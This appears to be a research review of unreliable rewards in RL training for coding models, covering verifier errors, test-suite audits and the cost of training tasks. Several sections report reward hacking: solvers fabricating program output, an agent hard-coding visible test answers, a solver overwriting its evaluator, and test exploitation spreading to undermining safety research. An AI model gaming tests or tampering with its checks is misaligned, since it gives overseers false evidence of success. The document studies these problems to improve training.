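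False positives were more harmful. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly all of the wrong answers were passing by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the solver had little to learn from. Of these cases, this is probably the most similar to a weak test suite, which also accepts work that is nearly right.

*Checking the Checkers* reports final success rates of 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. With "Certainly", the solver added the word at the start and then mostly solved the problem as usual. With "python", it wrote a program it couldn't run and made up the output. For the example above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

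Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They score attempts with the accurate verifier, then average the scores of the attempts that contain the trigger. The result is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, and negative if they tend to be worse. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, and common triggers with a positive one caused a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the solver could learn to use them.

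The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. When Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers only above the correct value, or only below it, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse. The one-sided errors seem to have pushed the solver towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Using an accurate verifier on some training steps helped. When it was used on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the solver usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Doing the same for code would require a much better test suite, or some other trusted check, on at least some training steps.

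### Training with a weak suite

These experiments used artificial mistakes in simple arithmetic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the mistakes of a suite that people use for training. The experiment trained the same model on the same 250 MBPP exercises with two suites. MBPP's original suite has about three tests per exercise, and the suite from MBPP+, a later project, has about 105 generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the design of the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss (1.5 percentage points).

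Zhang then tested the trained models on 292 exercises that they hadn't practised on, and scored all their answers with the larger kind of suite. The models that had trained with the larger suite scored 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on this gap, at 95% confidence, was 0.75 points, well within the limit. During training, however, rewards had been 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the larger suite. The original tests made training look more successful than it was, but didn't measurably reduce what the models learned.

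A loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound, would be a sizeable part of the benefit of training. With either suite, the models gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the others.

Zhang examined all 2,821 attempts that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests. Under written rules that a person had reviewed, 1,342 of them, or about 48%, were wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). The others failed for different reasons, such as MBPP+ tests that reject correct code, invalid inputs and time limits. An earlier version of the rules, which allowed for fewer of these problems, put the share of wrong code at 69%.

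MBPP+ has mistakes of its own, so the experiment compared two faulty test suites, one much larger than the other. The 0.20-point gap in the main result therefore doesn't isolate the harm from false positives.

Rewarding wrong code did so little damage, Zhang's evidence suggests, because training mostly kept mistakes the model was already making and didn't teach it to seek out gaps in the tests. About 15% of rewarded attempts failed the MBPP+ tests both early and late in training. On the exercise with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the solver hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang also sampled untrained models on 11 persistent kinds of mistake. For nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as after training.

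GRPO's scoring helps to explain this. When correct and wrong programs both pass, they receive the same score, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones. The danger comes from groups in which every passing program is a false positive, because all the positive scores then go to programs that fail the larger suite. These groups made up 11.9% of those with at least one passing program.

The contrast with the arithmetic experiments probably has another cause. The word "python" earned a reward on every question, so a solver could learn it once and use it everywhere. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ between exercises, so a program that wrongly passes one exercise's tests is no help with another's. A flaw shared by many tasks, such as a test program that the solver can edit, would be more like the trigger word.

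The weak tests were easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 attempts per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the MBPP+ tests. On exercises where this check found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded attempts during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The check requires the larger test suite but no training run, and a developer could use it to decide which tests to repair first.

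Zhang repeated the experiment with models from two other families and found a similar pattern. About 45% of the false positives were truly wrong code in one family and 63% in the other. The share of false positives also did not grow over runs of 800 steps with these models, although a modest rise could easily have gone undetected for one of the two.

All of this comes from a single-author preprint that used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises. Current frontier models are far more capable and might find gaps in the tests that these small models miss. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

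### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks. It had coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands, try to write 30 programs, each from a specification. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a reader for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

Each task has two test suites. The agent can see and run the first, which checks features separately. The second is hidden and checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both suites. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible suite minus the pass rate on the hidden one.

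The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program, but the gap between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests grew with size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap for programs under 10,000 lines was 21 points. For programs over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, which means that at least one agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Length explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), and some short programs also had difficult interactions between features.

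The number of visible tests may explain part of the trend. The shortest tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the longest averaged 54 for 45,600. That is about ten tests per thousand lines in the short programs and about one in the long ones. The results don't show that long programs would still have such large gaps if the number of tests grew in proportion to the code.

It's also debatable whether the whole gap is reward hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent that honestly builds each feature and fails to make them work together produces the same kind of gap.

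SpecBench tests finished models and doesn't train them, so it can't show how such a reward would affect a solver. It does show that continued work against visible tests doesn't reliably close the gap. The agents could revise their programs repeatedly, but the gap remained, and in several settings it grew. More capable models had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest had one.

### When exploiting tests spreads

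A wrong program that passes a weak test suite may still be a real attempt at the problem, but some solvers learn to tamper with the evaluation itself. In an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), summarised in the survey *Checking the Checkers*, the solver could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true success rate was 1.2%. But in work by Khalifa and colleagues, which the survey also describes, only two of eight models learned to tamper with the tests when their earlier training hadn't included examples of tampering.

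The main safety concern is that this behaviour may spread beyond programming tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to exploit the tests in its coding tasks, it also began to misbehave in other situations, including by trying to undermine safety research, although the training tasks hadn't asked for any of this.

They also prevented most of the spread by telling the model, in its training instructions, that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model continued to exploit them but misbehaved much less elsewhere. This suggests that whether the model saw the exploit as cheating mattered more than the reward itself. Zhang makes a related point about the leaky-suite experiment, where the wrong programs looked like honest attempts and involved no cheating. Its mild results are therefore weak evidence about a solver that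 knows it is exploiting the tests.

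## Correct solutions that the tests reject

Zhang and colleagues found tests in the training collection SWE-Gym that reject correct fixes. One belongs to the task iterative/dvc-3490, from DVC, a tool for tracking versions of data. The test relies on a private method and a private flag, which only the program's own code should use, and neither appears in the issue.

A correct patch that doesn't use the names the tests expect fails and gets no reward. Suppose eight attempts all fix the problem. If none uses the expected names, GRPO makes no update. If one happens to use them, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training reinforces a lucky guess even though all eight fixes are correct.

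### Details that the task leaves open

Some tests require an exact message. In getmoto/moto-4846, a task from a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, a user reports that removing a nonexistent permission raises no error, whereas Amazon's service raises ResourceNotFoundException. The test checks for this error and for a message that the issue doesn't give: "No policy is associated with the given resource." The model Zhang and colleagues used failed all eight attempts at the task. After they added one sentence stating the message, it succeeded in seven of eight.

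Other tests check behaviour that nobody asked for. In getmoto/moto-5137, a user asks for one function to return its results in pages, but a test also requires a second function to do this.

Whether a rejected fix counts as a false negative can depend on how one reads the issue. In a task from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, a user reports that a conversion adds an unwanted dimension to certain arrays. The user traces the fault to its cause and demonstrates it with the plain number 2. The test checks both an array and the plain number 5, so a fix that handles only arrays fails. One of the two AI models judging this task considered the test unfair because the issue was about arrays. The other considered the fix incomplete because the user had pointed out the cause.

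### One stored answer where several are right

Contest tests reject correct solutions when the stored test cases don't match the problem statement. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Listed solutions failed on 35 of the 122 test-set problems that have Python solutions.

They attribute the rejections to tests that accept only one of several right outputs and to inputs that break the problem's own rules. The invalid inputs, such as a zero where the problem allows only positive whole numbers, came from automatic changes to existing inputs. The figure of 35 is a number of problems, not solutions, so it doesn't show what share of correct programs the tests reject.

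Repository tests can also accept only one of several valid outputs. Two tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The merged fixes for these tasks sort the items and always pass. Brown and colleagues found that some fixes without sorting passed on some runs and failed on others. Across SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of tasks had flaky tests, which occasionally rejected even the merged fix.

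Answer keys in mathematics have a similar weakness. A checker may store "3 hours" and reject "180 minutes", or store 90° and reject 0.5π. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used checkers that compare answers by fixed rules. On average, they accepted 86% of correct answers, and on some datasets only 78%. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct.

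These figures describe the models and checkers of early 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest. It may matter more that one of the checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved complex questions whose answers were harder to match. Huang and colleagues also tried language models as checkers. Training with some of them improved results by more than 3 points over training with fixed rules, but the model being trained learned to exploit others.

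*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on reference answers instead of model answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the default version of Math-Verify, a popular checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, which should be easy to correct.

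Xin's percentages don't measure how often checkers reject real answers, because models don't produce these variations in the same proportions. The study also included no training, but it shows that two checkers can disagree widely about the same answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compared several checkers with 5,556 human judgements and found that the most accurate checker varied with the kind of answer.

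### OpenAI's audits

Better comparison rules can fix many of the grading errors in mathematics. Repository tests are harder to correct, because someone has to notice which details the issue omits. OpenAI tried to find these omissions in SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from February, describes a second review. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

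- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For pylint-4551, from a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. The task description doesn't mention this name, so many valid solutions fail before the tests can check what they do.
- In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for something the description didn't request. For sympy-18199, from a mathematics library, the pull request fixed three problems with one function, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.
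- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, but it is probably well below 59.4%, since o3 solved those 362 consistently.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the project. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Using such tests in training would reward the model for remembering a project's history.

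OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its creators had added human-written requirements to the issues, but many tasks still had problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

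The estimate also counts tests as "broken" when they are so lax that incomplete fixes pass, so it isn't a rate of false negatives. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the figure from the review with AI agents was 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, some of which may also have flaws.

### The SWE-Gym audit

SWE-Gym is a collection of training tasks, so errors in its tests distort rewards rather than the scores of finished models. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of its individual assertions, the separate checks within a test. They started with 2,265 of the 2,438 tasks, after removing duplicates and unusable tasks.

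They used two model families, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each with its own coding agent. Their main rule was that nobody could record an error on a model's opinion alone. Someone had to reproduce it by running code:

1. Both families compared every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. They saw the merged fix and the relevant code, but not how often any model solved the task.
2. If either family suspected that an assertion could reject a correct patch, each family's agent wrote an alternative fix. This had to follow the issue but differ from the merged fix in the suspected detail.
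3. The agent ran the tests on the alternative fix. The task received a false negative verdict only if the tests rejected the fix and the family that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. If the families disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's fix and they debated the case. This happened mainly for these reasons on 374 tasks, and the debates cleared 171 of them.

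Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but the claim that the fix is correct rests on a model's judgement. The fixes seem sound in other respects, since 98.3% of them passed every test of existing behaviour and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that had no suspected assertion.

The two families judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks, and 1,091 (55%) received a false negative verdict. Both families upheld the verdict for 963 tasks (48% of those judged). About half of the verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't request. Unspecified names or interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some verdicts had several causes.

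Two of the paper's authors checked a sample without seeing the verdicts or using AI. For 33 of 45 suspected assertions, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled the detail being tested. Those 33 included all 8 assertions from tasks that the base model (the model before training) never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks that it sometimes solved. Among 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept, one author found 3 with the same fault and the other found 1.

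The audit may therefore overstate the errors in tasks that the model sometimes solves, but it seems to miss few errors. When Zhang and colleagues put 79 cleared tasks through the full procedure, only 2 received a verdict, and the families disagreed about one of them.

Labels from a separate project, PAIChecker (2026), are broadly consistent with the audit's verdicts. Its human annotators marked SWE-Gym tasks whose tests or fixes went beyond the issue. The audit gave a false negative verdict to 82% of the marked tasks and 37% of the others.

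### Unsolved tasks

Developers often treat a task that the solver never completes as too hard. Zhang and colleagues compared such failures with their verdicts. They had the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task eight times, then sampled 512 tasks that it had solved sometimes or never.

In this sample, 57 of the 77 never-solved tasks (74%) and 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (20%) had a test that rejected correct fixes and that no acceptable change to the task statement could repair. The shares were 83% and 28% when tasks that such a change could repair were included, and 68% and 13% when only verdicts upheld by both families were counted. The difference is large under every definition, so a pass rate of zero is poor evidence that a task is hard.

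The repairs also help to confirm the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to task statements and accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs, after checking that each repaired task passed the audit and didn't reveal the solution. The model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight on the repaired tasks but didn't change on average on the unchanged tasks that they measured again.

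They couldn't repair a task like dvc-3490 this way, because their rules didn't allow private names in requirements. They could repair another DVC task, iterative/dvc-4005, because its test called a function that the statement could name. The model's successes on that task rose from zero to seven of eight.

The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A cheaper version might be possible, because Claude's first rating matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether tasks selected by a single rating would train a model as well as those selected by the full audit.

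### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

A common way to clean a training collection is to drop tasks that the solver never completes. Many of these tasks have faulty tests, but this pass-rate filter does not replace an audit, because it would have removed only 57 of the 142 faulty tasks in the sample (40%).

But when faulty tests reject all eight attempts, GRPO makes no update, so they waste computing time without pushing the solver in the wrong direction. When they reject some correct attempts and accept others, the solver learns to match the detail that separates them. Zhang and colleagues counted the groups in three training runs on the 512 tasks:

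| Tasks with faulty tests | Never solved before training | Sometimes solved before training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 57 | 85 |
| Share of the 512 tasks | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Groups with differing rewards | 21 | 461 |
| Share of all 2,365 such groups | 0.9% | 19.5% |
| Effect of a pass-rate filter | Drops them | Keeps them |

The filter removes 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups through which they affect training.

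One task it keeps, pandas-53409, comes from pandas, a library for handling data. A user asks for a warning that a function will stop accepting a certain kind of input, but doesn't specify the wording. The test requires the project's own sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two used the project's sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording.

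With two passes out of eight, standard GRPO gives each passing attempt +1.73 and each failing attempt −0.58. If the test accepted any suitable wording and those four attempts also passed, each of the six would get +0.58. Training on the faulty test therefore pushes the solver away from four patches that probably work and strongly towards the two that match the project's sentence.

Tasks that had never been solved are occasionally harmful too. During training on moto-5137, 30 of 40 attempts failed only the test for a second function that the user hadn't mentioned. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

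Not every update from a faulty task is harmful, since the tests may also reject patches that are wrong. To estimate the harm, Zhang and colleagues took 20 tasks that the solver sometimes solved, removed the faulty assertions and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward. Of 515 such attempts, 153 (30%) now passed. These appeared in 26 of the 49 groups of attempts with differing rewards, so in about half of those groups, training had pushed the solver away from at least one patch that failed only because of a faulty assertion.

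### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these errors affect the final model by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. They trained on each set for 80 steps with GRPO, using the same three random seeds.

The original set was the sample described above. The audited set had the same mix of difficulty, but its tasks had passed the audit, 42 of them after a repair. The filtered set replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved. The last set was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

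They tested the models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. Neither benchmark shared any repositories with the training tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that solved a task, averaged over three seeds.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro (638 tasks) | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
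| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with additional tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

The audited set outperformed the original by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. The results of some audited and original runs overlapped on each benchmark. Averaged across the two benchmarks, however, every audited run gained more than every original run, with gains of 2.8 to 5.1 points compared with 0.4 to 2.3.

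Filtering gave no such gain on average, but this result is less certain because one of the three filtered runs scored 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. However, the audited set stayed at least 1.6 points ahead of the filtered set whichever single run Zhang and colleagues left out.

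The benefit has at least two possible causes, which the experiment can't separate. The audit removed tasks whose tests trained the solver to match unstated details. It also replaced impossible tasks with difficult ones that the solver could eventually complete. These difficult tasks supplied 6.9% of the audited set's useful groups, while never-solved tasks supplied 2.6% of the original set's. The experiment also provides little evidence about repairing tasks instead of removing them, because so few of the audited tasks had repaired statements.

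The original and audited sets gave similar scores on 100 separate development tasks for the first 40 steps of training. The original set's score peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% at step 80, while the audited set finished at 53.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the gap keeps growing in longer runs, and they used only one model and one source of tasks.

In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false negatives mostly just delayed learning, because the solver could change how it wrote its answers. No similar general fix works when a test requires one project's wording, because knowing the right sentence for pandas doesn't help with moto. This could explain why false negatives did more lasting damage in repository tasks.

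### Adding tests against wrong patches

The audit also found many wrong patches that passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as wrong only if both model families judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke behaviour that the merged fix preserved. By this rule, 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches in the audited set were wrong. The evidence was inconclusive for another 37.3%.

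Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts into 493 new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. Training with these tests lowered the score by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and raised it by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs. On the tasks with new tests, rewards during training were about 13 points lower. But applying the new tests to patches from the earlier audited runs lowered rewards by about as much, so the solver had barely changed what it wrote.

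False positives may still be harmful. The new tests caught only about a quarter of those in a sample of passing patches from training. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so we can't tell from the scores whether the solver wrote fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues note that Arctic-SWE (2026) did report a gain from stronger tests. It strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks where it had found them too lax, but made only one run of each kind.

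## Whether human test-writing limits training

OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each task when it looked for flaws in part of SWE-bench Verified. If reliable tests always take that much effort, the supply of them could limit how quickly models improve. The argument goes like this:

1. Training needs a steady supply of tasks that the solver completes sometimes but not always.
2. Each task needs a check that gives the right verdict.
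3. Writing and auditing the checks takes skilled people.
4. Those people need more skill as models improve.

If all of this is true and nothing can replace the people who write tests, the supply of skilled labour limits how fast AI can progress, however many chips a company owns. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that reinforcement learning is hard to scale because developers must build most of the tasks from scratch, whereas earlier training could draw on the whole internet. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) say that making programs with test cases by hand is impractical at scale.

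### Tasks of the right difficulty

Barber and Denain, for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered figures from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments. An environment is the software and files that a model works with, such as a copy of a repository or a mock shopping site. A task adds an instruction and a grader to an environment. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both passes and failures.

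Several interviewees wanted the solver to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One said a developer might discard a task once the solver passes it about 70% of the time.

With a larger computing budget, a developer can train on harder tasks. If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing, 15% of groups of 8 attempts contain a pass, compared with 73% of groups of 64. Running more attempts can therefore make up for some of the shortage of well-matched tasks. Tasks that the solver never completes at first may also become solvable later in training. A varied collection stays useful for longer than any single task in it, but a solver that keeps improving will eventually have nothing left to learn from it.

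Some kinds of task need more accurate tests than others. Weak tests did little measurable harm in training on short exercises, while auditing the tests for repository tasks raised scores. Developers can tolerate some bad tests if they accept worse results. Still, Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked protection against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision.

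### Prices and spending

AI developers outsource much of the work. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups that sell environments. Data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI developers also have their own teams, and some work with software companies, which know their own products best. Engineers usually build the environment, while paid specialists such as doctors and lawyers design the tasks, write expected solutions and specify what earns a reward.

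| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the normal price | Barber and Denain |

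One copied website can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost across them. A coding task more often has its own environment, but a repository is fairly cheap to set up.

A task's price and contractors' hourly pay give a rough idea of how long the task takes. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by someone who trains models on such material, mentions advertised rates of $50 and $80 an hour. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If that share is typical, a task priced between $200 and $2,000 pays for about 2 to 27 hours of a contractor's time at those rates.

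In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, about 30 times as many as the main set of SWE-rebench V2, although part of the money would go on software and exclusive rights. Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that develop foundation models. The $614 million also covers evaluation and other kinds of human feedback, so only part of it paid for tests.

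Developers spend far more on computing than on human-made tasks. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A company with that budget could afford many more human-made tasks, but they might not be good ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't especially hard to find, but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher at a smaller AI developer worried about how to tell whether contractors were using language models to do the work. These accounts suggest that there are fewer people who can check the work than people who can write it.

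Mechanize, a startup that sells coding tasks, argues that developers should pay more for each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compare the price of a task with the cost of training on it. They assume that an attempt will soon use 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), that a million tokens cost $15, and that the solver makes 64 attempts:

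500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480.

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that skimping on the task makes little sense, because a poor one wastes all that computing time. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would probably soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models.

The $15 is what customers paid to use the model Grok 4, so it measures the cost to a developer only if the developer could have sold the same computing time at that price. The calculation also shows how much a bad task can waste, but not how much more a solver learns from a $2,000 task than from a $200 one. Most of the prices Barber and Denain collected are below the predicted level.

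### Whether the work needs more and more skill

Companies that sell expert labour say that human test-writing limits training. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled crowd workers to teams of engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Invisible's sales page, *Expert-built RL environments*, calls reward design "too consequential to automate".

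The sales figures suggest that demand is growing. A product head at Scale AI, another supplier, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). But companies may be buying more tests without each test taking more skill to write. Some tests stay easy to write as models improve. For example, the chain of 100,000 nodes exposes a slow tree program whether a weak or a strong model wrote it.

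Venkatkrishna and colleagues studied a related question with learned checkers, which are models that judge programs without running them. They trained the checkers on contest programs written by weaker models, then tested whether they could pick the one correct program from lists of two to five. Random guessing would pick correctly about 32% of the time.

| Programs to judge | Correct choices by the best 14-billion-parameter checker |
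|---|---|
| From weaker models, as in training | 88.0% |
| From stronger models | 83.7% |
| From weaker models, where the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 66.8% |

The stronger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, were all larger than the checker, but its accuracy fell by only about four points. Programs that were nearly right were much harder for it to judge. If better solvers make subtler mistakes, checks will have to improve too, but the experiment doesn't suggest that a checker must be as capable as the model it judges. However, the models are small and old by current standards, and choosing from a list of programs is easier than judging a single one.

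### Getting by with less labour

One test suite can grade any number of attempts. In Mechanize's example, a $2,000 task used for 320 attempts (five runs of 64) costs $6.25 per attempt, slightly less than the $7.50 of computing time each attempt takes. Suppliers also sell the same environment to several developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese AI companies buy the same products as American ones, and that each extra sale costs the supplier almost nothing. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, which developers keep for training later models. Reuse makes each task cheaper, but the solver learns less from a task as it masters it, so developers still need new ones.

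AI developers can collect coding tasks from repositories automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe an earlier version of SWE-rebench that turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks, and they expect the large AI developers to use similar methods. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

Another method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each repository by breaking working code. A language model might introduce a subtle error, or a simple program might remove a loop or swap the branches of a condition. If at least one of the project's existing tests then fails, the broken code becomes a task. Nobody has to write a new test, but the old ones may still be too narrow or too strict, as in SWE-Gym, so mining saves more work on writing tests than on auditing them.

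Models can also do much of the auditing. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use, a tiny fraction of the price of a commissioned task. Even Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), although salaries probably don't include what it pays contractors.

These replies are most convincing for code, which has a large archive of existing tests. In fields such as law and medicine, developers often grade with rubrics, lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, and Kourabi and Patel say that people still write most of these rubrics. A direct test of the bottleneck argument would hold computing time fixed and vary only the amount of expert labour. The SWE-Gym experiment comes fairly close, since better tests improved the result with the same number of tasks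 and training steps. But models did nearly all of that auditing, so the experiment doesn't show that people have to supply good tests.

### Three demands on a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives a more pessimistic view. The team argues that coding models now find it easier to produce a complicated solution than anyone finds it to check one reliably. It judges a reward by three criteria:

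- Scalability is whether a developer can produce the reward cheaply enough for training.
- Faithfulness is how much of what the user wants the reward measures.
- Robustness is whether the verdicts stay accurate on varied and adversarial attempts, including those of a solver that is learning to exploit them.

The team says that most methods meet only two of these:

| Method | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
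|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The table shows why human labour looks like a bottleneck. Experts can supply what tests and models lack, but they can't do so for millions of attempts. The table is only a rough guide, though, and the team's own experiments show that tests can be far from robust.

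To improve faithfulness, the team built a judge that audits repository tasks before training. The judge is a language model that can read the files, run commands and examine the tests. It checks whether the task statement is clear and whether the tests match it. The team measured the precision and recall (true positive rate) of the judge's verdicts against those of human annotators.

| What the judge decided | Precision | Recall |
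|---|---|---|
| The statement is clear | 100% | 83.1% |
| The tests match the statement | 75.9% | 87.2% |

These figures are for the version of the judge that was best at matching tests to statements. It was given worked examples and the merged fix, and its verdict was the majority vote of three runs. Annotators found a mismatch in about a quarter of the tasks whose tests it approved. The percentages in the second row fit counts of 41 out of 54 and 41 out of 47, so the sample was probably small. This judge could screen a large collection but would let many faulty tests through.

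Screening still seems to have helped. A Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found more low-quality tasks among those the solver never completed, in line with the SWE-Gym audit.

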